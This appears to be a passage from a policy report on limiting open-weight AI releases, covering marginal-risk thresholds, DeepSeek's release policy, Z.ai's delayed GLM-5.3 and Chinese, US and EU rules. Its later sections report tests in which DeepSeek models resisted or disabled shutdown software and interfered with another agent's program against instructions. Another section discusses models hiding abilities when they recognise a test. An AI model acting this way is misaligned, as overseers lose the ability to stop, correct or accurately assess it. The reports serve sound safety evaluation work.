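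The case for using marginal risk as the measure is strong. Withholding a model deprives its potential users of its benefits, and it protects nobody if attackers have an equally good alternative. Bengio and colleagues reported in January 2025 that experts broadly agreed on judging open release this way.

The trouble is that each release becomes part of the comparison for the next one. If a marginal rule lets every developer exceed the best existing open-weight model by up to *d* points, and that model scores *b*, then after *n* releases the best one can score

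*b* + *n* × *d*.

If the starting score were 32, for example, and each release could add up to five points, successive releases could score 37, 42, 47 and 52. The fourth would exceed the experts' line of 50, even though each developer followed the rule and added only a little.

Something similar happened on a small scale during the gpt-oss study, when other companies' releases made gpt-oss look safer to publish even though gpt-oss itself had not changed. SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better on biology than DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the most capable open-weight model available for comparison. Partway through OpenAI's work, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

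Besides making this comparison, OpenAI asked whether the model reached High. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should consider absolute risk as well, because a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous model without any one release standing out. An absolute limit would prevent this, but once one developer had published a model over the limit, all the others would have to hold back models that were no more dangerous. They would lose customers, and attackers would use the model that was already out. An absolute limit therefore works much better if it binds every capable developer before the first of them crosses it.

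The alternative the developer chooses for comparison also matters. OpenAI used o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get from a hosted model by tricking it. Real attackers would usually get less, since they have to get past the safeguards first. A developer that treats a hosted model without refusals as already available to everyone will underestimate what its own release adds.

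Concordia AI and Z.ai warn that small increases can add up, and advise developers to review their thresholds periodically. But they also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, recommending the most intensive tests and outside audits for models that exceed them and simplified evaluation for models well below them. If closed models improve quickly, a model well below them may still be able to help with an attack. Its red lines would still apply in principle, but a simplified evaluation might not reveal that it had crossed one.

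### Abilities added after release

A worst-case evaluation has to predict what other people will make of a model, and Z.ai's experience shows how difficult that is. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 through further training alone. On one benchmark that allowed two hours per task, the number of attack-development tasks the model could complete rose from 29 to 105, according to Z.ai's figures in Cornelißen (2026). Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

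If the company that built the model could not foresee the result, outside testers would probably have missed it too. The gpt-oss study could even have misled them, because training on hacking puzzles barely helped in that study. Z.ai succeeded with much broader training in coding and long tasks, the general skills that gpt-oss had lacked. A test that trains a model only on the forbidden subject can therefore underestimate what the model could do after broader training.

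Z.ai's result is best seen as an estimate of what a group in the framework's top category could achieve within about two months. It also suggests a modest safety margin may be too small. In the invented example, the ten points between the two limits would not cover a more than threefold rise in a model's score.

People can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article by the Italian IT company noze, describes an experiment in which the developers of a security benchmark gave an older OpenAI model different amounts of information about each software flaw. The model succeeded in 3.45% of tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most. A test score measures a model together with the tools and information it was given, and users can improve both every year.

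Popular models also change as they spread, because people fine-tune copies and then merge those copies with other models or compress them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how the versions in use drift further from the model the developer tested. Casper and colleagues add that research on attacks has focused on fine-tuning, although merging, compressing and removing parts of a model can also weaken its safeguards.

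Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change a model's training, its tools or the way they release it. This is sensible for a developer's own new versions, but it does not cover changes that other people make to old ones. A bad result would also come too late for copies already in circulation, though the developer could still warn hosting companies and people who defend computer systems, and withhold the next version.

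### Models that recognise a test

A model may also hide its harmful abilities when it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work on such models. Their statement of research priorities, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, also lists deliberate retraining for harm before release as a priority for testing open-weight models.

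Retraining should make it harder for a model to hide an ability, because the testers reward it for succeeding at tasks it would otherwise fail on purpose. This is another reason to include the training step, though it offers no guarantee. If a model does hide an ability, its developer is less likely to find out once the weights are public.

Models can also score too high by cheating. OpenAI gave gpt-oss web access during its hacking puzzles, so the researchers blocked every site they could find with published solutions, and they saw no cheating. An inflated score might lead a developer to withhold a model that is safe to publish, which would hurt users, including defenders who need a capable model on their own machines. But the developer could correct that mistake by publishing the model later, while a mistaken release can't be undone. This is a good argument for waiting when a test result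 is close to the limit.

### Staged release, vetted access and refusal

Staged release means giving people access step by step, with a decision before each step. A developer might first host the model for a few testers, then open the service to everyone, then give the weights to selected researchers, and finally publish them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends basing these decisions on demonstrated safety and the risks of each setting. Concordia AI and Z.ai write that developers should often ask which channel suits a model, not just whether to release it. They cite GLM-5.3, which Z.ai first gave to vetted security partners.

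The early stages are valuable mainly because they improve the worst-case evaluation. Casper and colleagues discuss an especially useful stage in which the developer lets outsiders fine-tune the model on its own servers. The developer would deliberately set few restrictions, to see what people would do if they had the weights. Hundreds of customers will try things that a small team of testers would not think of. If one of them produces something dangerous, the developer can delete it and reconsider the release. The stages also give defenders time to repair software before attackers have the weights.

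But the last stage, when the weights become public, has the same consequences whether it comes at once or after six months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, when it announced GLM-5.3, acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modify or use the model after that point. Staging helps when a test result is uncertain, or when a delay allows someone to reduce the danger. A model that clearly fails a test for help with biological weapons will still be too dangerous after a slow release, unless the world has become much better at stopping epidemics in the meantime.

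Vetted access can be permanent rather than a stage of release. A developer could let approved vaccine researchers use a model that it withholds from everyone else. Hosting the model on the developer's servers is much safer than sending out the weights, because a single recipient could leak them to the public. But some research requires the weights, such as work on how a model represents dangerous knowledge internally. A developer could invite those researchers to work on its machines, though fewer would be able to take part.

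Refusing to publish the weights is the safest choice for a model that fails the test, and the developer gives up less than it might seem, since it can still sell access to the model and publish a weaker one. The refusal mainly affects people who can't use a hosted service, such as a hospital that may not send patient records to another company. The developer could also publish the weights later if an independent group showed that the test had overstated the danger, or if defences improved enough to justify a higher limit.

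## Who already limits release, and do governments require it?

By early December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a written policy against publishing the weights of its most capable models unless it found a margin of safety. Other Chinese developers had delayed, withheld or weakened models. China, the United States and the European Union had no binding rule requiring developers to keep a model private if it fails a stated test. EU law comes closest, because it requires developers to reduce the risks of the largest open-weight models and lets the European Commission restrict those models.

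| Measure | Is it binding? | Who checks | Red line it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's release policy | No, the company can change it | A committee inside DeepSeek | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control |
| Delayed release of GLM-5.3 | No, though its licence binds large hosting companies | Z.ai | Cyberattacks |
| Alibaba's Qwen without weights | No | Alibaba | Perhaps cyberattacks |
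| Weaker cyber skills in Tencent's and Moonshot's models | No | The two companies | Cyberattacks |
| China's draft export list | Not yet, but exporters must already register | The commerce ministry, after exporters classify their own technology | Cyberattacks |
| US government tests of open-weight models | No | The government's testing body, CAISI | Cyberattacks, and to some extent biological weapons |
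| EU duties for models with "systemic risk" | Yes | The European Commission | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| US-China dialogue | No | Nobody | None directly |

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December, DeepSeek published a summary of its risk management policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each of these dangers, the company compares an unreleased model with other developers' models and assigns it a separate level, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

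| Level | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best hosted ones | An analysis of the red lines, strict safeguards and the committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the best models anywhere | The same, plus an internal record showing enough margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

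At L2, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

DeepSeek assesses publication of a model's weights separately from access through its website or programming interface. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, every model it plans to publish is tested in all four areas without the filters that run on its servers. A model could therefore pass the assessment for access through DeepSeek's servers but fail the one for publication.

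Besides switching off the filters, a worst-case evaluation would remove the model's refusals and train it further in dangerous skills. Neither 刘 nor IT之家 mentions a requirement for these two steps. Without them, DeepSeek will underestimate what a modified copy can do.

The company also tests what a model tends to do, since it regards a model that can deceive people but tends not to as different from one that does. Considering a model's tendencies is reasonable for self-replication during ordinary work, but they should count for little on weapons and cyberattacks, where users may change them on purpose.

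The levels also depend on what other companies have released. For example, Z.ai measured scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on browser flaws. DeepSeek need not use this test, but judged by these scores alone, a new DeepSeek model would be at L1 with a score of 50%, L2 with 60% and L3 with 80%. If an American company then announced a hosted model that scored 90%, the DeepSeek model with 80% would drop to L2, though it would be no less dangerous. If another developer published the weights of a model that scored 85%, the same DeepSeek model would drop to L1, which requires no red-line analysis.

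This is the familiar weakness of a rule based on marginal risk. DeepSeek's red-line analysis could correct for it at L2 and L3 if the company set its red lines in absolute terms. At L1, the ordinary safety tests are the only protection. They may be good enough, but L1 will include increasingly capable models as open-weight models improve.

### Who judges the margin of safety

DeepSeek itself judges whether the margin is large enough. Its new ethics committee approves all releases of weights at L2 and L3. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it considers this necessary.

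Such a committee has the technical knowledge to find problems and the authority to stop a release. But its members work for a company that says it is still committed to publishing weights, and some of them run its products. The record of the margin is internal, so outsiders can't check how large the margin was or whether anyone calculated it before the company decided to publish. 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

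DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its finished V4 Pro model and promised not to review, change or veto the findings, according to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026). In its report, published at the end of November, Concordia AI found that the August version was much safer than the April one. The model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, but in some cases it resisted being shut down. Concordia AI also warned that the improvements relied on safeguards that a skilled attacker could get around.

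Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with core members from Tsinghua University, tested another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, without funding or special access from the company. After a warning that someone was about to shut it down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

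The difference between 39% and 2% is encouraging for anyone who writes careful instructions, but less so for open weights, because many people will run the model without thinking to add that sentence. Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's hosted service through its public programming interface, not a downloaded copy. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

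Outside assessments like these would be more useful if they informed the decision to publish a model. Concordia AI's report on the August version of V4 Pro appeared about three months after DeepSeek released it. The policy allows outside experts to be involved earlier, but only by invitation.

### Two weeks' delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai had delayed a release for safety reasons before DeepSeek published its policy. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it gave access to a small group of selected partners and said that the weights would follow in about two weeks, once it had finished its security assessments. It published them later that month. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. (Concordia AI later wrote its framework for open-weight models together with Z.ai.)

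Z.ai used the time partly to strengthen the model's safeguards. It added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Most of these measures stop being effective once the weights are published, and Anthropic's later tests suggest that the published model kept much of the sensitive ability.

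The company also looked for flaws in other people's software and alerted the affected organisations before it published the weights. It says it found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. This work probably did more to protect the public than the new refusals did, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses. But two weeks is a short time for such work compared with the four months' head start that selected defenders had with Mythos Preview.

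Z.ai staged the release and set a date for it, but did not publish a score that would have made it keep the weights private. The delay was a release limit only if the company would have cancelled the release after a bad result. It may well have been willing to do so, but it had already promised its customers the weights.

GLM-5.3 also has a stricter licence than GLM-5.2. Companies that sell access to hosted models and earn more than a stated amount must first pass a security review by Z.ai, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). This review could make the model safer for everyone who uses it through these companies, though it doesn't cover private copies.

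### Withholding weights and weakening a model

Alibaba presented the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, the journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November. Qwen had been one of the most downloaded families of open-weight models in the world. Tencent and Moonshot instead reduced the cyber skills of their models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, before release.

Withholding the weights keeps all the safeguards of a hosted model available and works for every red line at once, even for dangers that nobody tested for. But Alibaba also has a commercial reason to do it, since customers who can't download a model have to pay the company for access. Ding and Anderson describe the decision as part of a wider effort to limit misuse by hackers. Without a stated test that the model failed, it is hard to tell how much safety influenced the decision, or whether Alibaba would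 withhold the next model too.

A developer that weakens a model accepts that people will modify it and tries to leave them less capability to build on. This approach fits the Beijing statement's wording on cyberattacks, which limits what a system can do, and it preserves most of what people value about open weights.

How well weakening works depends on the method. Filtering the training data has been the most durable method so far, but it suits biology better than hacking. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, thinks removing material on cyberattacks from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well, though not perfectly. Ding and Anderson do not report which method Tencent and Moonshot used, or how the models scored before and after.

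They report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot became better at defence and worse at attack. That would be ideal if it lasted, but further training could restore some of the lost hacking skill, as Z.ai's rapid improvement of GLM-5.2 suggests. A good test of Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore measure how much of that skill a capable outsider could restore, and how much that would cost.

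A limit on release may come too late to prevent self-improvement, another of the Beijing red lines, because a developer can use a model to build its successor without releasing anything. Some American companies have limited training instead. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI that takes part in its own development.

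### China's draft export list

China's commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October to add 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of the 23 that concern AI, the draft would ban exports of six and require licences for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

The proposed bans include AI that generates malicious code and keeps changing it, and AI that assists cyberattacks on sensitive systems such as critical infrastructure, defence and government networks. AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence, since defenders use it too. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the commerce ministry says it is worried such technology could reach "non-state actors or malicious entities", a concern close to the reasoning behind the red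 line on cyberattacks.

A separate entry covers the core technology of large models, including their weights. Jincheng Tongda &amp; Neal read the draft as setting alternative thresholds, any of which could be enough:

- training that used at least 10²⁶ calculations
- at least 2 trillion weights
- a "world-leading" level of ability

The last of these covers models that rank in the world's top ten on measures including performance, usage and safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The newspaper says the size threshold applies to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could harm national security or public safety if it leaked, whereas the law firm puts such data in a separate entry.

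The size thresholds would be a poor guide to danger. Kimi K3 has at least 2 trillion weights, but it built no complete exploit in the British and American tests. GLM-5.3, which did much better at hacking, has only about 750 billion. It would probably fall below the threshold for training calculations too. A common rule of thumb is

training calculations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens,

where the active weights are those the model uses for each token. GLM-5.3 has about 40 billion active weights. If Z.ai trained it on 50 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, the result would be

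6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵,

or roughly an eighth of the threshold. The "world-leading" clause is therefore the one most likely to cover a model like GLM-5.3. It is also the vaguest of the three. A top-ten ranking changes whenever another company releases a model, and it rewards popularity, which has little to do with whether a model can attack a power station.

Even a model above the thresholds could probably still be published. The commerce ministry's answers, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), show that the proposed treatment depends on how a model leaves China:

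| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The developer hosts it, and people use an app or programming interface | Outside the rules |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence |
| The developer publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic licence available |
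| The weights are already public | Outside the rules |

An automatic licence would let the export go ahead almost as soon as the company reported it. A developer could therefore find it easier to publish its weights for anyone to use than to send them to a single foreign bank. The unenforced American export rule of January 2025 has the same oddity.

The proposed bans could matter more, because a banned technology would not qualify for a licence. It is unclear whether they would apply to a general-purpose model that can also hack. Ding and Anderson describe the ban as covering AI tools "capable of" attacking critical infrastructure. Read literally, that might include GLM-5.3. Jincheng Tongda and Neal put more weight on what a system is designed for and whether it is mainly aimed at sensitive targets. On that reading, the ban would not cover a programming model, no matter how well it could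 attack a network.

Part of the announcement is already binding. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and the requirement also covers exports that had already begun. It applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The law firm gives licensing model weights as an example, but it is less clear whether publishing them for free download counts. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

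Registration does not require the ministry's permission. In *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim system in earlier revisions of the list, and thinks the government is collecting data to help it decide what to license. The government could also use advance notice of a release to privately persuade a company to wait. But that would depend on officials' judgement, and foreign observers would struggle to tell it from the company's own decision.

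The draft also serves aims that have little to do with red lines. It would ban exports of models trained on China's most sensitive data, regardless of their capabilities, and it also covers solar panels and gene therapies. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards cyber abilities as strategic assets. A government with that view might keep a dangerous model from foreigners but use it itself, and such a policy would be a poor basis for a universal red line.

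Chinese companies were releasing weaker or closed models within weeks of the proposal, before it became law. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the government's signals. The timing supports that, but two months before the proposal appeared, Z.ai had already delayed GLM-5.3, so companies were also acting on their own concerns.

### The American debate

CAISI has tested several open-weight models, but the US government has not limited their release. The government also runs voluntary safety reviews of new models, separate from these tests, and MacCarthy has criticised it for reportedly leaving open models out of them. An American developer can currently take part in the reviews with a hosted model but apparently has no equivalent for an open one.

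CAISI's assessments give companies and hosting services useful information, but they don't automatically trigger any action. If CAISI published a result showing that a Chinese model crosses the cyber red line, the developer could still publish the weights the next day. So could an American developer in the same position, unless the government found another legal power to stop it.

The debate in Washington has been mostly about Chinese models, and one idea is to make American companies liable for hosting them. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be looking for ways to regulate open models as they approached the abilities of closed ones. By then, attackers had used AI agents built on open-source software against Taiwan's government, according to researchers at the security company Dream.

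A rule on hosting would reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would do little to enforce a red line. It would restrict models based on their country of origin, so it could block a harmless Chinese translation model and allow a dangerous American one. To enforce a red line, the government would have to apply the same capability test to models from every developer it can regulate, and seek agreement with the governments of those it can't.

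### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Chinese threshold, has systemic risk. On the rough estimate above, GLM-5.3 would be slightly over the EU threshold. The Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

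Developers of such models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though protecting against theft serves little purpose once anyone can download the weights. They must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, but they don't need its permission to publish the model.

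A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties. According to the European Union (2025), the code's safety chapter describes current best practice for the most advanced models, and developers can rely on it to show that they comply with the law. Companies that sign the chapter commit to writing a safety framework, deciding in advance what level of risk they would accept, and releasing a model only if it stays within that level. They should also consider how they distribute the model and attacks such as fine-tuning.

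The code singles out almost the same four dangers as DeepSeek's policy, but also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek also uses the term "systemic risk", so it may have had European law in mind. Under the code, the developer still chooses how much risk is acceptable, but the Commission can question that choice, whereas nobody outside DeepSeek can question its committee.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw or recall it.

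If the weights are already public, the Commission could make the developer take down its download page, close its hosted version in Europe and offer a safer replacement. It could not retrieve the copies on private computers, and a threat of fines would have little effect on a developer with no business in Europe. The power to restrict a model is therefore most useful before publication, but the Act does not require the developer to wait for the Commission's answer before publishing.

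The Act also places few duties on people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. The rule spares people who fine-tune models for harmless purposes, but it also leaves the original developer as the only party with a duty to consider what modified copies could do.

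### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have discussed AI at the highest level, but none of the results made public mentions model weights. After President Trump met President Xi in September, the US government announced a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. The two countries also planned to exchange practices for testing models before release. A third result is an unwritten understanding about AI in military decisions.

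If a released model were used in an attack, the government that noticed first could warn the other through the incident channel. The warning might give the other government time to repair software or alert its hospitals. But neither government could use the channel to withdraw the model, so the channel supports the cyber red line only by limiting the damage after someone has crossed it.

The exchange on testing is more relevant to a release limit. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States and China would share methods for evaluating advanced models. Hoje Macau reports that neither government mentioned these talks in its statements after the summit, so it is unclear whether the plan has progressed. If it does progress, Chinese and American testers could at least compare results for the same model, which they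 would need to do for the global testing Amodei has called for.

Even with shared methods, each country could decide for itself what happens to a model that does badly. One government could require the developer to keep the weights private while the other automatically licensed the developer to publish them. People in both countries could then download the model.
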